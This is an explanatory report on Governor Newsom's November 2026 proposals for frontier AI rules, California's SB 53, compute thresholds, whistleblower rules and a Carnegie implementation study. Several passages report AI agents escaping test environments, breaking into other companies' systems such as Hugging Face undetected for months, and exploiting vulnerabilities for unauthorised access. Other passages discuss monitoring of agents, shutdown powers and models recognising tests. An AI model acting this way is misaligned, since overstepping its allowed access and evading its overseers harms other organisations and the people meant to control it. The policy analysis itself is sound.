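# Newsom's Proposal for Frontier AI Rules in California and His Case for It as a Federal Template

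## What Newsom released in Washington, and how it came about

On 18 November 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom was in Washington, D.C., to release "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", a report by a state agency that recommends new California law on the most powerful AI systems. He told reporters that it was "a template for how we should be doing it federally as well", according to Rubio-Licht's *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (2026). He also asked Congress and President Trump to review and adopt the framework or, failing that, to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). A federal floor would matter to California because states could still exceed this national minimum.

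In that day's press release, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), Newsom's office marked four elements as new:

- The state, and no longer the companies themselves, would set baseline safety standards for AI developers.
- Developers would have to submit to independent testing and verification while they train, develop and deploy their models.
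- State officials could order a developer to stop running a dangerous model immediately, a power known as emergency shutdown authority.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs more capable AI, which in turn designs its own successor, with little or no human input.

Politico's reporters described the plan more bluntly that day, in a passage that Political Wire reproduced in *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as ‘Template’ for Washington* (2026). They wrote that California officials could intervene in a company's work if they judged that its models risked "going rogue", and that independent monitors would be based inside the laboratories. They also called the plan a roadmap to legislation that Newsom wants state lawmakers to pass, so its immediate audience was in Sacramento even though he released it in Washington.

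Two days earlier, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over an intrusion by its AI agents into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. There were also technology outages that week, and their cause is in dispute.

### Why a state regulates frontier AI

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, currently the kind of model behind ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. California law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The public fears that prompted Newsom to act concern rare and very large harms. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) gives the examples of an AI system that creates a bioweapon or brings down the power grid.

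Both harms would cross state lines, so preventing them seems to be a job for Congress. California took it up partly because many of the companies are there. According to *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Newsom signed in September 2026, the state has 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Newsom had convened the year before, argued from the same fact that California, as the "epicenter of global AI innovation", had an unusual opportunity to support the technology while dealing with risks that reach well beyond its borders.

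Newsom's other argument is that nobody else is acting. The September order blames "inaction by Congress", and the November press release accuses Trump of leaving regulation to the companies. These are a political opponent's words, but AI legislation is in fact moving to the states. *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026) cites a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures of more than 600 AI bills in 47 states, up 24 percent in a year, and names Illinois and Massachusetts beside California as leaders. Some senior AI executives had hoped to avoid this shift to the states. Rubio-Licht identifies its weakness: without a federal framework, each state's rules reach only as far as its border. Newsom is appealing to Washington to get past that limit.

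### From the veto of SB 1047 to the September order

Newsom had rejected some of the same ideas two years earlier, when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, on 29 September 2024. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill would have required frontier developers to have safety and security protocols before training began, to be able to shut a model down, and to complete risk assessments and put safeguards in place, subject to third-party audits, before release. It would also have prohibited the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a new agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to supervise the field.

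Newsom called SB 1047 "well-intentioned" but gave two main reasons for vetoing it, according to Michigan Public (2024). He said its stringent requirements could burden the state's leading AI companies in a global race, and that it focused on the biggest models although smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous or more so. The November recommendations partly address the second objection, since Newsom's office describes the baseline standards as applying to "all AI developers". The objection about burden applies to them as it did to SB 1047. Nick Maduros, who heads the agency that wrote the report, asserted in the press release that safety and innovation are "two sides of the same coin", but this gives no estimate of what compliance would cost.

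The group of AI researchers and experts that Newsom had convened in 2024 published a report in June 2025 that used empirical research, historical analysis and simulations to propose a policy framework. Newsom then signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 built on the experts' recommendations and was a lighter law than SB 1047, concerned mainly with disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The Governor of California (2025) explained at the signing that the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law every year.

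Events in 2026 moved faster than that yearly cycle. On 30 March Newsom issued an order on the state's own purchases of AI, meant to "raise the bar" for companies that want state business, according to Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026). In early September he signed two laws about outside checks on AI. SB 813 sets up a system for approving independent verification organizations (IVOs), which assess AI models and companies for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both laws, according to Curi.

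By then the public mood had changed. Kuang describes several incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' systems. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI development to slow down. Trump dismissed such calls as a "conspiracy". In the preamble to the September order, Newsom cited the agents' hacking, some of it undetected for months, and apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to make bioweapons. On 17 September he suggested a special session of the legislature, and he signed the order the next day.

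### What the order asked and what the agency answered

Executive Order N-9-26 contains three instructions to the Government Operations Agency, each with a deadline:

1. By 1 May 2027 the agency must develop and publish the application requirements, procedures and criteria for IVOs.
2. By 1 December 2027 it must complete a second set of preparatory duties under state law and begin the work that follows from them. The order gives only a section number here, but since Newsom's office says that the order speeds up both September laws, this must be the auditor registry under AB 1405.
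3. By 16 November 2026 it had to send the governor recommendations for changes to the state's AI safety laws, after consulting national experts and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives incident reports under SB 53.

The agency wrote the November report in response to Newsom's third instruction, which was to judge the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of amendments on at least four matters. The agency went somewhat further than he asked on each.

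He asked first about requiring every large frontier developer (a company that trains frontier models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year) to embed IVOs on its premises for periodic audits. The agency said yes. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of statements, Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, lists "mandatory embedded evaluators" among the agency's proposals. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal think tank LawAI, notes in the same collection that the agency left it to the legislature to decide who selects and pays the auditors. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports a suggestion that the state consider assigning the evaluations itself, so that companies do not hire their own examiners. A statute could make verification mandatory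 early in 2027, possibly before the agency publishes its criteria for approving verifiers, which are due by May.

The agency departed furthest from the wording of the order on the documents that developers must file, such as safety frameworks and risk assessments. Newsom had asked about verification under standards that an IVO found adequate, which would have let a private body judge both the standards and the company. The agency recommends that the state set minimum standards and that IVOs check compliance with them. Johnson adds that the state would refer to national and international standards when setting its own.

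The order's best-known item was the "kill switch". Newsom wanted advice on requiring developers to build one for frontier models and having an IVO continually verify that it worked. The order did not itself require a shutoff, as CBS News explained in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), and it did not say who would decide to use one. The agency proposes that developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut a model down, and that the state have the power to order a shutdown. Johnson says that power is for cases in which a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The agency has in mind several layers of intervention rather than a single on-off control, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

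SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Newsom's last question was how to widen the definition of those incidents to cover a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those recently in the news. The agency recommends broader reporting. It also recommends shortening the deadline for most incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, a change the order had not mentioned. Newsweek notes that developers would still have 24 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk.

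The cap on RSI falls outside the four questions in Newsom's order. The closest the order comes is a remark in its preamble that some company leaders had called on the industry to "pace the development" of AI. Bullock, who thought the report excellent, was surprised to find the proposal there and described it as a ban, which is stronger than the "power to cap" in the press release. The agency was free to include it because Newsom had asked for recommendations on "at least" the four matters, and it went beyond them elsewhere too. Johnson's list of the recommendations includes protection for whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees, disclosure of the computing power that developers use to automate AI development, and a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a public cloud-computing project. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes third-party auditing of frontier AI, highlights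 another recommendation, under which heavy spending on AI research and development would make a company a large frontier developer whatever its revenue.

### Who wrote the report

Johnson writes that a panel of experts drew up the recommendations. According to the Governor of California's release, however, the Government Operations Agency developed the report in consultation with Cal OES and four outside experts, whom Newsom had named on 23 September, less than eight weeks before the deadline. The experts' involvement therefore does not prove that each of them supports every recommendation.

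The four were:

- Jason Goldman, the first Chief Digital Officer at the White House, who was also an early product leader at Google and Twitter and sits on the board of the Center for Shared AI Prosperity.
- Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on AI alignment and on the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI.
- Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study, who was for a time acting head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.
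- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies the governance of frontier science and technology and a former senior advisor to the United States AI Safety Institute.

Goldman, Nelson and Reich have all worked in or for the federal government, which is useful experience for a plan meant to influence national policy. Nelson and Reich argued for stricter oversight on the day of the release. In remarks that Newsroom America reproduced, Reich said that a frontier AI company's cafeteria gets more oversight than the models the company designs.

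### Legal status, and Newsom's own position

The November report does not bind any company. The agency can advise the governor, but the legislature must pass a bill, and a governor must sign it, to impose new duties on developers or create a new power to order shutdowns. Until then, SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405 remain the law. Congress and the president do not have to respond.

Newsom has little time left to sign such a bill. He leaves office in January 2027, and state legislators cannot propose new bills until 7 December. AVERI urged him to call a special session or act under his existing powers. Otherwise the work passes to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The order's two remaining deadlines, in May and December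 2027, also fall in Becerra's term.

Newsom's interest in AI will probably outlast his governorship. Johnson reports that he is widely expected to run for president, and Curi calls him "a presumptive presidential candidate" for 2028. Other politicians are competing with him on the issue. In the week of the September order, Kamala Harris, the former vice president, called for slower development of advanced AI, and Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois promoted his own AI bill. A candidate has an obvious reason to release state recommendations in Washington and contrast them with Trump's record, but that does not affect whether they would work. Curi observes that one part of Newsom's September programme, his position on a kill switch, matched what the frontier laboratories were already working towards.

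## What California's existing law requires, and which companies it covers

Until the legislature acts on the November report, SB 53 contains most of California's requirements for frontier developers. It was the first state statute specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and most of its requirements concern disclosure. Each company decides how to manage the risks of its models, but it must publish its approach and follow it.

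### Which companies, which models and which risks

Whether the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to a company depends on how much computation the company uses to train a model, and how heavily it applies depends on revenue. The law defines a foundation model as an AI model with broad training data, general output and uses across a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (roughly, single additions or multiplications). Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has begun to train one, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

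Affiliates' revenue counts, so a large corporation cannot avoid the heavier duties by placing its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. The law uses the previous year's revenue, which delays those duties for fast-growing companies. A company that earned $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which has a narrow meaning in the statute. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

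- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from other software used with a model if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

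The single-incident rule also leaves out harm that builds up gradually. If a model acting alone committed a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but they would not meet the $1 billion threshold unless a court treated the thefts as one incident. The intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems resembles the second item on the list, but the risk of such an intrusion counts as catastrophic under the statute only if the damage could foreseeably reach one of the statute's thresholds.

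### What a developer has to do

Suppose a company has trained a frontier model and had $600 million in revenue last year. It must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company uses national and international standards, the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, the safeguards it applies at those thresholds, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), the response to critical safety incidents, internal governance, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new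 version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Much of the report is basic information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results and, as Paul Hastings' *California enacts new AI safety and transparency laws* explains, disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. The developer can put all of this in a system card, the document that AI developers commonly publish with a new model.

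The law requires no transparency report for a model used only inside the company, however capable it is. But every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. According to Paul Hastings, companies may submit these summaries confidentially, so the public may never learn what is in them.

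Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their frontier models, and they may not punish certain employees for raising the alarm. The heavier duties depend on revenue:

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
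|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Publish a basic transparency report at release | Yes | Yes |
| Include summaries of risk assessments in that report | No | Yes |
| Send Cal OES summaries on internal use | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliation against protected whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Provide an anonymous internal channel for warnings | No | Yes |
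| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

As the last row shows, a smaller frontier developer has duties under the statute's AI chapter but faces no civil penalty under that chapter for neglecting them. Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation regardless of the employer's size. A large frontier developer risks a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and far less for the biggest developers. Several violations could add up to more, although the statute does not specify how a court should count them.

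### What the law leaves to the companies

SB 53 holds each company to the safety framework it writes for itself. The law sets no minimum safeguards, does not require models to pass a test before release and does not bar companies from building any particular capability. This gives companies a reason to make vague promises, since they risk a penalty if they fall short of ambitious and precise ones. A framework that left out a required topic would violate the law, but one that covered every topic unambitiously would not obviously do so.

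The legislature deliberately left companies to design their own risk management, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and required them to disclose the evidence behind it, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study first published by the Carnegie Endowment. The hope is that these disclosures will give lawmakers better evidence for later rules.

SB 53 also does not require an outside audit. A large frontier developer must describe its approach to using third parties and the extent of their involvement in its risk assessments, but it can apparently meet both requirements by saying that it used none. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. According to a California Assembly analysis from September 2025, legislators removed that requirement and raised the revenue threshold for large frontier developers to address opponents' concerns.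 The mandatory verification in the November report is therefore a stronger version of a requirement that the legislature dropped a year earlier.

### How to work out whether a model is over the threshold

Developers do not have to publish how many operations they used for training, and the transparency report has no entry for it. An outsider who knows the size of a model and the amount of text it learned from can still make an estimate with a common rule of thumb:

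training operations ≈ 6 x parameters x training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or fragments of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only these "active" parameters.

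A model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens gives

6 x (2 x 10^11) x (1.5 x 10^13) = 1.8 x 10^25 operations,

or 18 percent of the threshold. Doubling both the size of the model and the amount of text would multiply the total by four, to 7.2 x 10^25, and the model would still not be a frontier model. With the original 15 trillion tokens, it would need more than 1.1 trillion active parameters to cross the line. With the original 200 billion parameters, it would need about 83 trillion tokens.

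This covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Under SB 53, the count also includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Each token that the model writes and then learns from costs roughly 8 operations per active parameter, 2 for the writing and 6 for the learning. The model in the example has 8.2 x 10^25 operations left before it reaches the threshold, so it would have to write and learn from about 51 trillion tokens, which would take some four and a half times as much computing as its pretraining did. (This assumes that the writing counts too. The statute refers simply to computing for reinforcement learning,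 and a company close to the line might argue about what that includes.)

California has good reason to count these later stages, because they can make a model considerably more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The test set-ups differed, so the exact gaps may not mean much.

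A model can also become a frontier model over several rounds of training. Suppose a company uses 7 x 10^25 operations for pretraining and 2 x 10^25 for reinforcement learning, then releases the model. Its total of 9 x 10^25 is under the threshold. A year later, the company uses another 2 x 10^25 operations to train the same model further. The new version's total is 1.1 x 10^26, so it is a frontier model and needs a transparency report, even though no single training run was that large. The operations used to train two separate models from scratch are not added together.

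### Most of the year's Claude models were under the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. According to Radar Digital, he attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms and argues that training compute is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

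The figure appears to cover roughly what SB 53 counts. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. It also quotes the statement that many models used "considerably less". The two counts may differ for models that Anthropic built on earlier ones. SB 53 adds the computing for the earlier model to the total, and it is unclear whether Anthropic did the same.

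If it did, most of the Claude models that people could use in 2026 were not frontier models under California law. Anthropic would almost certainly remain a large frontier developer, because one model over the threshold is enough, even an unreleased one, and Kaplan wrote "most", not "all". But the duties mainly apply to individual models, so SB 53 would not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report for a Claude model below the threshold, apply its framework to it, or include it in the summaries for Cal OES. Anthropic may still do these things voluntarily. If it lost control of such a model, the event would not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

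Anthropic did not say which of its models exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user, guesses that Mythos and Fable, the company's most capable line, do and that Opus 5.5 probably does too, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 fall below it. Nesov is an outsider and had to lower earlier estimates after Kaplan's post. If the current estimates are about right, SB 53 still covers the strongest Claude models but misses several that were only slightly less capable.

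Other companies could be affected more, because a developer whose models all stay under the threshold is not a frontier developer, whatever its revenue and however capable its models are. SB 53 does not require it to provide a framework or report incidents, and the law's whistleblower rules do not apply to it. As algorithms improve, more companies could reach a given level of capability while staying under the threshold. Nesov gives the example that if Fable 5.0 took 3 x 10^26 operations, and methods that became available later in 2026 are about three times as efficient, a new model of the same ability would need about 10^26. Even a slight further improvement would put that model under the threshold.

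The threshold is still useful. Developers are still building larger models, and Nesov expects Anthropic's next big pretraining run, in 2027, to use about 1.5 x 10^27 operations, 15 times the threshold. If the most serious dangers appear first in the largest models, a compute threshold will cover the models that first pose them. It is also practical, because a company can calculate the total before training starts, whereas nobody knows a model's capabilities until it exists. Its weakness is that a smaller model can do the same things a year or so later.

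In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that additional legislation may then be necessary. The July 2025 version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, so that the law could keep up with the technology, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025). Under the final act, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature has to pass a bill to change them. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a definition covers a particular company or model, which they mostly cannot do at present.

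### What the November report would change

AVERI highlighted a recommendation that would change the revenue test by counting heavy research spending. In the Governor of California's collection of reactions, AVERI refers to "significant investment in AI R&D" without giving a dollar figure. The effect would depend heavily on the amount the legislature chose.

The change makes most sense for a company that has raised a lot of money but sells very little. For example, a start-up might have $50 million in revenue, spend $2 billion a year on research, and train a model with 2 x 10^26 operations for its own use. Under current law, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would not have to publish a transparency report, because it has not released the model. Because its revenue is low, it would also not need a framework or have to send Cal OES summaries on internal use. It would have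 to report a critical safety incident, but would face no civil penalty for failing to do so. A company that used AI to try to design better AI, and kept the results private, could be in a similar position. With a spending test, the start-up would have the same duties as OpenAI or Anthropic.

Replacing only the revenue test with a spending test would not solve the problem that Kaplan's figures show, because a large frontier developer must also have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company that spent $2 billion on research and stopped at 8 x 10^25 operations would still not be covered. AVERI's wording could also mean that heavy spending would be enough on its own, without the compute test. That change would be much larger and would fit Kaplan's evidence better, but the agency finished its recommendations more than two weeks before he published that evidence.

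Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project also lists "fixing scoping in existing state laws" among the agency's proposals. The baseline standards for "all AI companies" in the Governor of California's press release seem to go further. Taken literally, they would cover a five-person firm that sells a chatbot for dentists. A rule aimed at catastrophic risk is unlikely to extend that far, and AVERI's remark about who should qualify as a large frontier developer would be largely irrelevant if size no longer mattered. A bill would have to specify which standards apply to which companies, and the cost to smaller developers would depend on those provisions.

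### The first year of disclosure

Some developers published a great deal in 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes more than 60 pages to one threat, a misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) operating in high-stakes settings. Its argument rests on eight numbered claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists reasons the argument might fail, e.g. that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Outside experts can examine and dispute such an argument step by step.

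The risk report also shows how much a company decides for itself. Anthropic describes the threat, sets the thresholds, assesses its own models against them and draws the conclusion. Since its previous risk report, it had updated its thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. SB 53 allows such changes to a framework if the company publishes them with its reasons. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment. Anthropic wrote the report as part of its own Responsible Scaling Policy, however, so it cannot be credited to SB 53.

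Detailed disclosure did not prevent serious incidents during the law's first year, when, according to GovAI, AI models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. By October 2026, New York and Illinois had also enacted frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

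### How late amendments narrowed whistleblower protection

Disclosure works only if someone can tell when a company's account is false, and that person will often be an employee. SB 53 protects employees who report that their company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) finds the protections inadequate overall but credits the law for secure reporting channels, protection of internal reports and the requirement to post notices of employees' rights.

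The main criticism is that the whistleblower protection covers too few people. The bill covered employees and contractors of large developers in July 2025, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The final act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models, a salesperson who hears that the company has misled a customer, or a contractor who tests models for dangerous behaviour would probably not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrowing to late amendments and argues that many insiders are still open to retaliation.

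Nobody has fully explained why this happened. The Assembly made a major set of amendments on 5 September, less than four weeks before Newsom signed the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). Senator Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press shortly after it passed that he could not recall the details, and a spokesperson would not name the people and organisations involved. Letters obtained by the newspaper show that opponents had objected strongly to the earlier whistleblower provisions. Industry pressure is therefore a plausible explanation, but the letters went to other committees and do not show who asked for the final wording.

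Employees outside the safety teams still have some protection. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large frontier developer to break its own framework, so the general law should protect an ordinary engineer who tells the attorney general that the company skipped a risk assessment it had promised. It may not protect an engineer who believes a model is dangerous even though the company has fully followed its framework, because without a state safety standard there may be no violation to report. Only "covered employees" can rely on SB 53's separate protection for warnings about danger.

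The November report's standards could help whistleblowers indirectly, because a practice that breached a state minimum would be unlawful and any employee could report it as such. Contractors would still need a separate provision, since the general law protects employees. The agency's recommended provision would restore a protection for contractors that was in the bill until the summer of 2025.

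## The Carnegie study of how to put the law into practice

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify: Implementing Frontier AI Policy in California and Beyond* on 10 November 2026, eight days before Newsom's release. The study covers how California should put SB 53 into practice. Scott Singer of Carnegie led a group of 13 writers, two of them from GovAI, a research institute that also carries the study on its website. SB 53 leaves many practical points open. For example, it requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework but does not specify how detailed the framework must be. Singer's group expects the state's first decisions on such points to shape how California manages AI risk for years.

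### The evidence dilemma

Legislatures face what Singer's group calls an evidence dilemma in regulating frontier AI. Acting early may lock in bad rules, because the technology can change faster than the law, but waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed to serious risks.

California has already run into both problems. The legislature's 2025 compute threshold apparently missed most of the 2026 Claude models, and changing it would take another bill. The risk of doing too little became clear when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack, so OpenAI apparently had no duty under the law to tell the state about it. Senator Scott Wiener calls this a mistake.

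For catastrophic risks, acting early seems better because the legislature can amend a bad threshold, but nobody can undo the release of a biological weapon. Yet a bad early rule does harm beyond the paperwork it creates. Officials who enforce a useless test have less time for the dangers it misses, and a company that has passed the test can cite it as proof of safety.

### Evidence first, stricter rules later

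Singer's group presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, since the state can collect evidence before it commits itself to detailed rules. The argument in the Carnegie study's summary has four steps:

1. Frontier developers hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design and carry out their own risk management.
2. The developers disclose the evidence behind their practices.
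3. Government bodies verify what the companies claim about the risks and about how well their safeguards work.
4. Lawmakers use the results to write better rules, in California and possibly in Congress.

The phrase "trust but verify" comes from the experts' report of June 2025. It reappeared a few weeks later in Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, which announced major amendments to SB 53.

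The third step matters most, because without it lawmakers would have to base later rules on what the companies say about themselves. It is also the weakest part of the current law. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the campaign group ARI, objects that SB 53 offers "no systematic way to verify compliance". ARI expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

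Suppose a company tells Cal OES that its monitoring reliably catches AI agents that try to leave a test environment. An official can compare this claim with the company's published framework, but cannot repeat the test without the company's help. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders can hardly confirm a report's accuracy without access to the company's internal models and the infrastructure around them.

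Honest companies can also leave things out. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, claims that developers' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and omit important matters, such as rogue copies of a model. That is a harsh judgement from someone who wants more legislation. But companies also cannot disclose what they have not noticed, and some of the hacking that Newsom cited in his September order went undetected for months.

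### The writers and their later employers

Some of the study's writers had helped shape the policy they were assessing. Singer, Ian Klaus and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar also helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, from which SB 53 took its approach. Two weeks after Newsom signed the law, Singer and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, who also helped write the 2026 study, recommended it in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025) as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

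Others have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law. According to the Carnegie study's authorship notes, Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, which must comply with SB 53, and Michael Chen works at Cal OES, which receives the incident reports. Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, was on the study's advisory group but did not help write it. All three finished their work on the study before they moved, according to the notes.

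The moves do not show that anyone slanted the text, and a company trying to avoid regulation would have little use for a study that concludes SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Still, developers have most reason to like the first step of the argument, that companies should design their own risk management, so that step deserves more scrutiny.

### Which companies to cover

The study's summary lists three choices that California must make early: which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort information about incidents. The summary recommends no answer to any of them, and Singer's group concedes that some implementation questions will stay unresolved in such a fast-moving field. The statute and the first year of practice make the options fairly clear.

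California could keep using computing power and revenue to decide which companies the law covers. Both tests are easy to apply, but they miss efficient models and well-funded labs with little revenue. The spending test that AVERI welcomed in the November report would cover those labs. It would also start arguments about accounting, because a bill would have to define AI research spending, including whether to count chips that a company also uses to serve its customers.

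Another option is to base coverage on how a company uses AI internally. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers use their most capable systems internally first, and that the greatest risk of losing control arises during that use. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. If the paper is right, revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a company can run thousands of agents before it has any customers. But officials would need inside information to decide whether the law applied, and they get such information mostly from companies the law already covers.

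Adding a spending test to the revenue test seems better for now, because a company can work out whether it is covered and a laboratory that spends billions can afford to write a framework. Agreeing on the exact figures may take longer than it should. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, notes that disagreements over definitions and scope have often delayed legislation.

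### How detailed a framework should be

SB 53 tells large developers which topics to address but, as an early California Assembly analysis noted, prescribes no particular standards for their plans.

Human review of AI agents' work shows how much this leaves open. A developer could promise in its framework that "our staff review activity flagged by our monitoring systems". According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, after automated filtering. The promise would also be true if staff read every flagged transcript, so a reader of the framework could not tell which company was being careful.

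The state could ask companies to commit to specific numbers. The attorney general could enforce a company's promise to review 5 percent of flagged transcripts, for example. But that number might soon make little sense. If better monitors cut false alarms by 90 percent, 5 percent of the remaining flags would be too few to review, and if the number of agents grew tenfold, the company might not have enough staff to keep up. SB 53 allows the company to revise its framework, but if it did so every few months, its commitments would constrain it very little.

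*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests standard templates as a compromise that would make reports comparable without dictating too much of their content. It adds that developers could save work by publishing redacted versions of the summaries they already send to the state in confidence, but it does not estimate what reporting costs them.

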